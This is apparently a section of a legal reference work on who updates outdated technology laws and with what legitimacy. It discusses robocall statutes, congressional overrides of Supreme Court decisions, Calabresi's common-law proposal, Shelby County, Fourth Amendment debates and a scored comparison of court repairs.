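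Some updates change how a law is read but not its text, and these can be reversed. The robocall law refers to "calls", and in 2003 the FCC read the word to include text messages. At the hearing in *Duguid*, Facebook's lawyer said that courts had "essentially updated the statute to keep up with the times" (Andrews 2026, *The TCPA and Texts*). Andrews works for a legal foundation that had argued against the FCC's reading. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit refused to apply that reading to lawsuits under the do-not-call rules. According to WilmerHale, one reason was that the Act's definition of a solicitation distinguishes a "call" from a "message". Companies and consumers had relied on the wider reading for over twenty years, and those in three states now have to work out where it still applies.

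### Reach

How much of a law a court can repair depends on what the litigants put before it. According to footnotes in the Supreme Court's *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants, Inc.* (2020), the consultants did not challenge the separate ban on robocalls to home phones or the FCC's exceptions for package deliveries and some health-care calls. Those rules therefore stayed as they were, although the FCC's exceptions also depend on what a call is about. The German court likewise reviewed only one of the two powers in each police law, because the complainants had not properly argued against the other.

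A court also sees only the record in its case. Brazil's justices used two disputes about social networks to write a rule for almost every online service. They heard wider arguments, but a year later they had to add an exemption for services unlike the social networks in those cases.

A court also cannot create an agency or give it a budget. Brazil's Court imposed duties on platforms, but a presidential decree was needed to give the data protection agency the job of supervising them. Utah's legislature, by contrast, regulated AI and created an office to study it in the same Act. This limit on courts matters most for rules that need constant adjustment, because someone has to collect the evidence for each change.

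When a high court does act, its ruling can apply widely. The judgment on passenger data bound every EU member state at once, and Brazil's ruling binds every other court in the country. An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a whole law, but only if the law includes one. Delegated power is usually narrower. For example, the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold, but only legislators can change what the Act requires of a model above it.

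### What the comparison leaves out

Sixteen cases from five jurisdictions are too few to support a success rate for any method. They also include only cases in which someone sued, a law was about to expire, or officials had a power that people were watching. Nobody has counted the outdated technology laws that no one challenged, so the share that courts repair must be lower than the table suggests, perhaps much lower. The table also omits routine amendments that legislatures passed without a dispute, which may be the most common kind of repair.

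*When Common Law Ages* (2024) suggests that the active courts in the table are not typical, at least for the United States. It analysed the citations in nearly four million American judicial opinions issued between 1800 and 2000 and found that courts became increasingly inclined to follow established paths. The data cover all fields of law and end before most of the disputes discussed here.

A better test would start with the laws rather than the lawsuits. Researchers could list every technical definition in a country's communications statutes in, say, 1996. They could then record when the facts behind each definition changed, whether anyone repaired it, and who did.

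### Do legislatures answer courts?

Researchers have systematically studied one part of the process, namely how often the US Congress responds when the Supreme Court interprets a statute. In 1991 the legal scholar William Eskridge searched congressional committee reports and found that between 1967 and 1990 Congress had overridden 121 of the Court's decisions. Lawyers had previously assumed that Congress rarely responded.

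Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, applied the same method to later years and found that overrides had fallen steeply. Congress overrode an average of 12 decisions per two-year term from 1975 to 1990, 5.8 from 1991 to 2000, and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012. Hasen blamed polarisation, arguing that the two parties had once joined to reverse the Court, but that an override now usually required one party to control nearly all of the government.

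Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, searched more widely by also checking a legal database for every decision it marked as superseded by statute. They found 286 overrides of 275 decisions. They counted 104 overrides in the 1990s, the peak, and only 28 in the 2000s, with the fall coming after 1998. They argued that polarisation alone could not explain the fall, because Congress was already badly divided in the 1990s. They gave more weight to Congress's shift after 2001 towards terrorism, taxes and health care, where court decisions matter less.

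The two counts differ partly because they measure different things. If Congress rewrote bankruptcy law and thereby changed the result of an old case that no legislator had mentioned, Christiansen and Eskridge would count this as an override, but Hasen would not. *Conscious Congressional Overriding of the Supreme Court, Gridlock, and Partisan Politics*, a reply to Christiansen and Eskridge's study, defends the narrower definition but accepts that their wider search found 25 deliberate overrides that Hasen missed. Adding these to Hasen's figures gives about 71 overrides for 1991 to 2012, or between six and seven per two-year term. That is still a little over half the earlier rate, and a wider search would probably raise the earlier rate too. Both sides therefore agree that overrides declined markedly, and the reply found that the decline continued through 2014.

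Christiansen and Eskridge expected overrides to recover as old statutes came under pressure, as SCOTUSblog notes, while Hasen's side expected little recovery until polarisation eased. The override counts end too early to show which side was right. The legal scholar Duncan Hosie, quoted in Political Wire's *How the Supreme Court Broke Congress* (2026), still describes a Congress in decline and a Court gaining power, but gives no new count there.

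The most important finding for outdated laws is that routine updates fell more than other overrides after 1998. Most overrides had been updates of this kind, often with support from both parties, rather than rebukes to the Court. Telecommunications was among the fields with few overrides even when overrides were common. Congress also seems to respond more readily to decisions it disagrees with than to laws that are out of date. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, which covers 1946 to 1990, found that Congress overrode decisions it disagreed with ideologically.

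These counts exclude constitutional rulings such as *Barr*. Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?* reports a study that found Congress overrode 12 of the 41 decisions that struck down federal laws under Chief Justice William Rehnquist. That is 29 per cent, while the usual estimate for statutory decisions is below 10 per cent. A legislature may respond more quickly when a court strikes down a law than when the court only interprets one, but the legislature cannot reverse the constitutional rule by statute. *An Analysis of Policy-Based Congressional Responses* finds that Congress often restores the policy but has limited success against the Court's legal rules.

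### Relying on a reply

*Duguid* is a fair test of whether Congress will modernise a law when the Court declines to. Two weeks after the decision, members of both parties promised to follow its effects closely, according to Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021). Mintz's *Monthly TCPA Digest July 2022* (2022) describes a later bill that could have undone the decision. Senators introduced another bill in 2024, but it did not address the autodialer definition until its sponsors reintroduced it in 2026.

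The new version would cover equipment that can use "a list of telephone numbers" and dial them "successively without human intervention", according to Klein Moynihan Turco's *TCPA Rules To Change?* (2026). This is close to the middle course that the Court could not take. It would reach companies that dial from databases and probably spare most ordinary phone users, although a phone with the right app might still have the "capacity" to dial this way. The bill does not settle whether a text is a call. In April 2026, five years after the decision, the bill was still at an early stage. The median wait for decisions that Congress did override was 4.64 years, which does not count the decisions it never overrode.

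State legislatures have moved sooner. In June 2025 Texas amended its telemarketing law, reviving the risk of autodialer lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *NEW ATDS BATTLEGROUND* (2025). Goodwin describes a series of such state laws in *Consumer Financial Services* (2026) and expects more. These laws give some Americans an updated rule, but a company that calls nationwide has to follow several different ones.

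Christiansen and Eskridge expected that if Congress stayed silent, federal agencies would update their readings of the law and courts would defer to those readings. *Loper Bright* ended that deference, so an agency now needs explicit power to update a rule, which only Congress can give it.

A court that hands a problem to a legislature should therefore plan for the possibility that the legislature does nothing. If it writes an interim rule without an end date, the rule should be one that could reasonably stay in force for ten years. The court can also set a deadline, but the Hessian example is a limited guide, because the government there had a majority in parliament and wanted the power back. Where most legislators are content to see a law disappear, it will lapse at the deadline.

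Even a new statute takes effect slowly in the courts. *Communication Breakdown* (2020) reports a study that compared citations to Supreme Court decisions before and after the Court overruled them or Congress overrode them. Judges quickly stopped relying on overruled decisions, but ten years after an override they still widely cited the old decision as binding. One likely cause is that the main legal databases rely on later judgments, not statutes, to flag a decision as out of date, and took more than four years on average to flag an overridden one. They often did so within months when Congress had openly rejected the Court's view, but took several years when it had only updated the law. Legislators updating a rule can shorten the delay by stating in the statute which decision they mean to replace.

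## Who has the authority to update a law: the dispute over legitimacy

If a legislature does not respond when a court changes a law, the change stays in force, so it matters whether the judges had the authority to make it. American scholars have argued about this for more than forty years. Much of the argument concerns a proposal to let courts update statutes openly, without first finding a constitutional violation.

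### Calabresi's proposal

Legislatures find it easier to pass a statute than to revise one, so a law can outlive the majority that wanted it. In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge, proposed that courts be able to revise such laws as they revise judge-made rules. *Common Sense About the Age of Statutes* (MacIsaac, 1983) sets out the two conditions for doing so: the statute no longer fits the surrounding law, and it lacks support in today's legislature. A statute's age does not settle whether it meets either condition. Even a recent law, if passed in a panic, might meet both.

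According to Brown's (1983) review of the book, also titled *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes*, the court could then change the statute, cancel it, or keep enforcing it while telling the legislature to reconsider. Legislators would still have the final say because they could re-enact the old statute unchanged.

One of Calabresi's examples was the guest statute, a type of law that stopped passengers who rode for free from suing a careless driver. If a state's courts have since let almost everyone else sue over careless injuries, a judge might find that the guest statute no longer fits the rest of the law, guess that legislators would not pass it now, and let a passenger sue. The statute's supporters would then need a majority to bring it back, whereas before the ruling its opponents needed one to repeal it. A sunset clause shifts the burden in the same way, but here a judge chooses which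 law is affected and when.

### Do courts already do this covertly?

Calabresi's case rested partly on candour, because he believed that courts were already getting rid of outdated statutes by stretching the constitution. Divine (2015), in *Statutory Anachronism as a Constitutional Doctrine*, recounts his treatment of *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraception and recognised a constitutional right. Calabresi thought the Court could have set the ban aside as obsolete. Connecticut could then have re-enacted it, which the constitutional ruling prevented. Gilmore had made a similar complaint in 1979, in *Putting Senator Davies in Context*, that turning an unpopular statute into a constitutional question frees the law from one constraint but places it under another that is harder to escape.

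The evidence for a widespread practice is thin. MacIsaac doubted that Calabresi's few cases showed a trend, and thought judges could keep many statutes current through ordinary interpretation. For example, courts have used an 1899 law on rivers and harbours against modern industrial pollution. The technology cases are not much support for Calabresi either. The German, EU and Indian courts objected to powers that were too broad from the start. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court did use the constitution against an outdated rule, but it said openly that the facts had changed.

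Judge Richard Posner was just as open about updating a law in *Hively v. Ivy Tech* (2017), which asked whether the 1964 federal ban on workplace sex discrimination protects gay employees. The law professor Blackman quotes the separate opinion in which Posner called his method "judicial interpretive updating" and admitted that the Congress of 1964 would not have accepted the result. The Supreme Court reached the same result in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), but held that the 1964 text had always covered such cases. American judges evidently still prefer not to claim a power to update statutes.

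Calabresi later described a narrower power. In 2009 remarks that Blackman quotes, he said that courts can update a statute only if the legislature has delegated that power to them, and he called this the central theme of his book. MacIsaac had read the book as treating express delegation as desirable but unnecessary. The later version is much easier to defend, but it would let courts update few outdated laws, because few statutes invite judges to develop them as American antitrust law does. Jack Davies, a Minnesota state senator, had proposed a statute that would let courts modify or overrule any other statute after twenty years, but no legislature appears to have passed it.

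### Mandate, fit and guesswork

Hutchinson and Morgan (1982), in *Calabresian Sunset*, object that Calabresi's proposal moves power from elected legislators to judges, even though he says legislators keep the last word. Legislators have little time and many competing demands, so they may never reconsider an old statute, and the judge's provisional answer then becomes final. Calabresi cannot easily reply that legislators will correct bad rulings, since his case assumes that they seldom revisit old law. Congress now overrides the Supreme Court much less often than it did when he wrote, which supports the objection.

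Calabresi answered that judges have always made common law without a direct mandate, and that comparing one rule with the rest of the law is what they do best. MacIsaac points out that this argument defends judges' competence but doesn't establish their authority. The analogy with common law is also weaker than it looks, because a statute, even an outdated one, is an elected body's decision, and judges override no such decision when they revise a common law rule.

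Brown suspects that judges simply want the last word because they learned at law school to rate judge-made law above legislation, but this is speculation about motives. Brown's more useful point favours Calabresi: legislators have more freedom when a court rules that a statute is obsolete than when it rules that the statute is unconstitutional, because they can answer the second ruling only by redrafting the law or amending the constitution.

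Measuring how well a statute fits the surrounding law is also a problem. Calabresi compared that law to a fabric woven from court decisions, statutes, agency rulings, jury verdicts, patterns of enforcement and scholarly criticism. MacIsaac finds no guidance on what to do when these conflict. Hutchinson and Morgan add that the surrounding law may itself survive only through inertia. A modern privacy statute might appear not to fit with ten older ones that remain only because nobody has repealed them. MacIsaac concedes that most of the fabric will be irrelevant in many cases, as with the guest statute, and that judges make similar comparisons when they overrule precedents.

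The second condition requires a court to guess how legislators would vote. Many statutes are part of a bargain, and the same legislature might have rejected them on their own. Divine gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that passed the House of Representatives by seven votes in 2010. It would probably have failed a year later under a Republican majority, but a court that struck it down for that reason would have deserved severe criticism. Calabresi replies that legislators can correct a wrong guess, but this again depends on their having time to do so.

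Calabresi's method is also limited because it works best for a rule that a court can drop without replacing, as it could drop the guest statute. A technical definition usually needs a replacement. Congress would probably not write the 1991 autodialer definition today, so it might meet the second condition. But a judge who declared it obsolete would have to decide what should count as an autodialer instead, and that choice would determine which companies face class actions.

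### Can a law become unconstitutional by going stale?

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. A formula selected places that had used literacy tests or similar devices in November 1964 and where fewer than half of potential voters had registered or voted in that year's presidential election. The approval requirement was temporary, but Congress kept renewing it, most recently in 2006 for 25 years. The newest data in the formula dated from the early 1970s.

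In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the Voting Rights Act's formula for deciding which jurisdictions needed federal approval to change their voting rules. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "current needs" must justify the law's "current burdens". In Mississippi, black voter registration had risen from 6.7 per cent in 1965 to 76.1 per cent in 2004, above the white rate. The majority would not "try our hand at updating the statute ourselves" and left Congress free to write a new formula, which it does not appear to have done. Without a formula, the Act's approval requirement applies to nobody. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court had not held a federal civil rights statute unconstitutional since the nineteenth century.

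Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent focused on who decides whether a law is still necessary. Congress had held 21 hearings, compiled more than 15,000 pages of evidence and renewed the Act by 390 to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. It had found that states now weakened minority votes by subtler means, such as redrawing districts. Ginsburg also criticized the majority's reasoning because a law that works reduces the evidence that it is still needed.

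Divine sees the Court's decision as close to Calabresi's method. The Court had warned Congress about the formula in 2009, waited four years, and acted when Congress did nothing. But the decision did not meet Calabresi's second condition, which was to let a statute stand if a current majority reaffirmed it. The Senate had reaffirmed this one unanimously seven years earlier. Divine relies on the Court majority's statement that Congress could not have enacted the formula from scratch in 2006. In context, the majority meant that doing so would have been irrational, not that Congress lacked the votes.

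Divine uses this and older cases to derive conditions for striking down a stale law. The law must come close to a constitutional limit, or the constitution must use words that let judges follow changing standards, such as "cruel and unusual". A court must also have warned the legislature, or the legislature must be too stuck to do its job. Finally, the ruling must be narrow enough for legislators to respond to it.

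*Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) meets these conditions best. Alabama had not redrawn its electoral districts for about sixty years, although its constitution required it to do so every ten. Some state senate districts had 41 times the population of others. The legislators who could have fixed this owed their seats to the old map, so voters could hardly correct it by voting. Outdated technology laws rarely raise this problem, because legislators' seats don't depend on how those laws define terms such as "autodialer".

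Other litigants soon cited *Shelby County* against laws they considered out of date. In *Do Laws Have a Constitutional Shelf Life?*, Larsen mentions marijuana enthusiasts and funeral-home directors among them. Larsen finds the decision puzzling because it seems to treat the passage of time as a separate reason to strike down a law, and proposes a more principled approach. Gorod, in *Proceed with Great Caution*, is also sceptical of the decision.

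Ponomarenko (2014), in *Changed Circumstances and Judicial Review*, proposes a more practical distinction. If a constitutional test depends on how well a law serves its purpose, judges must consider whether the facts have changed since it passed. If the test depends on what legislators intended, only the facts at the time of enactment should normally count. This explains why cheaper phone plans were relevant when the robocall ban faced strict scrutiny in *Barr*. In *Duguid*, the Supreme Court agreed to decide only what the autodialer definition meant, so the decline of number generators was legally irrelevant. German law relies more on legislators, who have a duty to monitor laws and correct them.

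### Kerr and Solove on competence

A court with the authority to update a law may still do it badly. The legal scholars Orin Kerr and Daniel Solove debated this problem as it applies to the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. In 1928 Justice Louis Brandeis argued in dissent that the amendment should cover every unjustified intrusion on privacy, whatever the technology. In *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (2004), Kerr found that nearly every commentator agreed with Brandeis, and he argued against that view.

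Kerr argued in an article that while a technology is changing quickly, courts should keep their constitutional rules modest and let legislatures write the main ones, because judges have trouble understanding a new technology, predicting how it will develop and foreseeing how their rules will affect it. Kerr's summary of the article on The Volokh Conspiracy stresses the institutional advantages of statutory privacy rules. Kerr returned to the point in another post there, *The Fourth Amendment, New Technologies, and the Case for Caution*, after some of the Justices struggled to understand pagers at a Supreme Court hearing.

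In the title of a reply, Solove called this a "misguided call for judicial deference." Balkinization's *The Fourth Amendment, New Technology, and Judicial Deference* (2005) introduced the reply. Solove argued that Congress had left large gaps in its privacy statutes and had often reacted to new technology more slowly than the courts. Judges also make many of their mistakes because they have to fit new technology into old statutes, so having Congress write more of the rules would not spare them that difficulty.

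Surveillance law offers a good example for each side. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover wiretapping. Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, but the Court did not reverse itself until 1967. Congress also acted early on e-mail, in 1986, but it let investigators obtain messages without a warrant once they had been stored for more than 180 days. That made some sense when few people left old mail on a provider's computer. By 2010 many people kept years of mail there, and a federal appeals court, not Congress, required a warrant.

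Two examples cannot settle the question, but they suggest that legislatures may be better at writing the first rule for a technology than at revising it. If so, Kerr's argument is strongest for new technology, and Solove's for older rules.

Kerr later gave judges a larger role. *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) describes courts as tightening or loosening protection when new tools upset the balance between police and citizens, with judicial delay as one limit on this. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's more recent work, describes an approach that applies older rules to digital settings by analogy wherever possible. The remaining dispute is largely about how long judges should wait before acting.

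### The authority behind expiry dates and officials

Calabresi thought courts were better suited to updating laws than sunset clauses or agencies. He considered a fixed expiry date too mechanical, because it ends some laws worth keeping and leaves newer ones in place after they have failed. It also lets a minority end a law that most legislators support by blocking its renewal, since 41 of the 100 US senators can block most bills.

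The lapses of 2026 are poor examples of this danger, because more members voted against renewal than for it both in the European Parliament in March and in the US House of Representatives in June. The Voting Rights Act shows a different weakness, since its expiry date led Congress to hold months of hearings and then keep the same old formula. Even so, a sunset clause has clearer authority than a court that revises a statute on its own initiative, because the legislature chose the date. American states already used such clauses widely when Calabresi dismissed them. MacIsaac counted 44 states with some form of sunset law, including Florida, where one led to the deregulation of trucking.

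Calabresi argued against having agencies update laws because they grow cautious, come to protect the companies they regulate, and know their own statute too well to notice when it no longer fits with other laws. Hutchinson and Morgan thought he was inconsistent to raise constitutional objections to agencies while dismissing the same objections to courts. An agency using an express power to update a law has the better claim to legitimacy, because the legislature gave it that job.

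That claim to authority covers only the task legislators described. The European Commission has a strong claim over the compute threshold because elected legislators specifically delegated that decision. The Indian government's claim is weaker for its removal deadlines, which it set under a general power to make rules.

### Scoring the court repairs

Five features make a court's repair of a law easier to defend. First, the repair enforces a constitutional right, which is a job the constitution gives the court. Second, the change is narrow, so most of the legislature's choices survive. Third, if the ruling leaves a gap, the court sets a deadline for filling it. Fourth, any interim terms leave legislators free to choose something else. Fifth, legislators have a realistic chance to reply, which requires both the legal power to do so and some reason to use it.

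The scores below are this reference's own analysis. "Not needed" means that the ruling left no gap that someone had to fill at once.

| Court repair | Rights basis | Narrow change | Deadline | Interim terms that do not bind | Realistic chance of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse police data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hamburg police data | Yes | Yes | Not needed | None written | Yes |
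| US robocall exception | Yes | Yes | Not needed | None written | Partly |
| India, section 79 | Yes | Partly | No | None written | Yes |
| California, AB 2839 (posting election deepfakes) | Yes | No | Not needed | None written | Yes |
| California, AB 2655 (platforms' duty to remove them) | No, a conflict with a federal statute | No | Not needed | None written | No |
| EU passenger data | Yes | Partly | No | None written | Partly |
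| Brazil, platform liability | Yes, but disputed | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| *Shelby County* | No, equality between states | Only on paper | No | None written | Partly |

The columns do not matter equally, so adding them up would be misleading. The rights basis matters most, because a court without one needs some other rule of higher law, as the judge had with AB 2655, or has only Calabresi's theory to rely on. The chance of reply matters almost as much, because it determines whether a provisional answer stays provisional.

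Hesse does best on legitimacy because its parliament could choose different limits, had to act by a fixed date and did so. Critics dislike the law it passed, but a legislature's freedom to respond includes the freedom to pass a bad law, and the new complaint lets the Court review it. In the EU case, the judges based their limits on fundamental rights, so ordinary legislation cannot restore five-year storage for everyone. Legislators can still write those limits into the directive or replace them with others that protect passengers equally well.

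The scoring leaves out how a repair affects the litigants. In *Barr*, severance preserved most of what Congress had enacted but, as Gorsuch objected, gave the people who had sued nothing they wanted.

Brazil's ruling scores worst among the repairs based on rights, and three justices would have kept the statute as Congress wrote it. It was also the only ruling in the table that replaced a clearly outdated technology rule. These facts are connected because the assumptions behind Article 19 had failed for many kinds of content at once, so a narrow ruling would have left much of the problem in place.

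The Court could still have issued a narrower ruling. It could have required platforms to act on notices about fake profiles, which were the problem in one of its two cases, and presumed platforms at fault for unlawful paid advertisements. The court-order rule could have stayed in force for everything else while Congress worked to a two-year deadline. Victims of other unlawful posts would have waited longer for protection, but lawmakers who wanted stricter duties would have had to seek a majority for them. The ruling instead imposed most of those duties without a vote in Congress.
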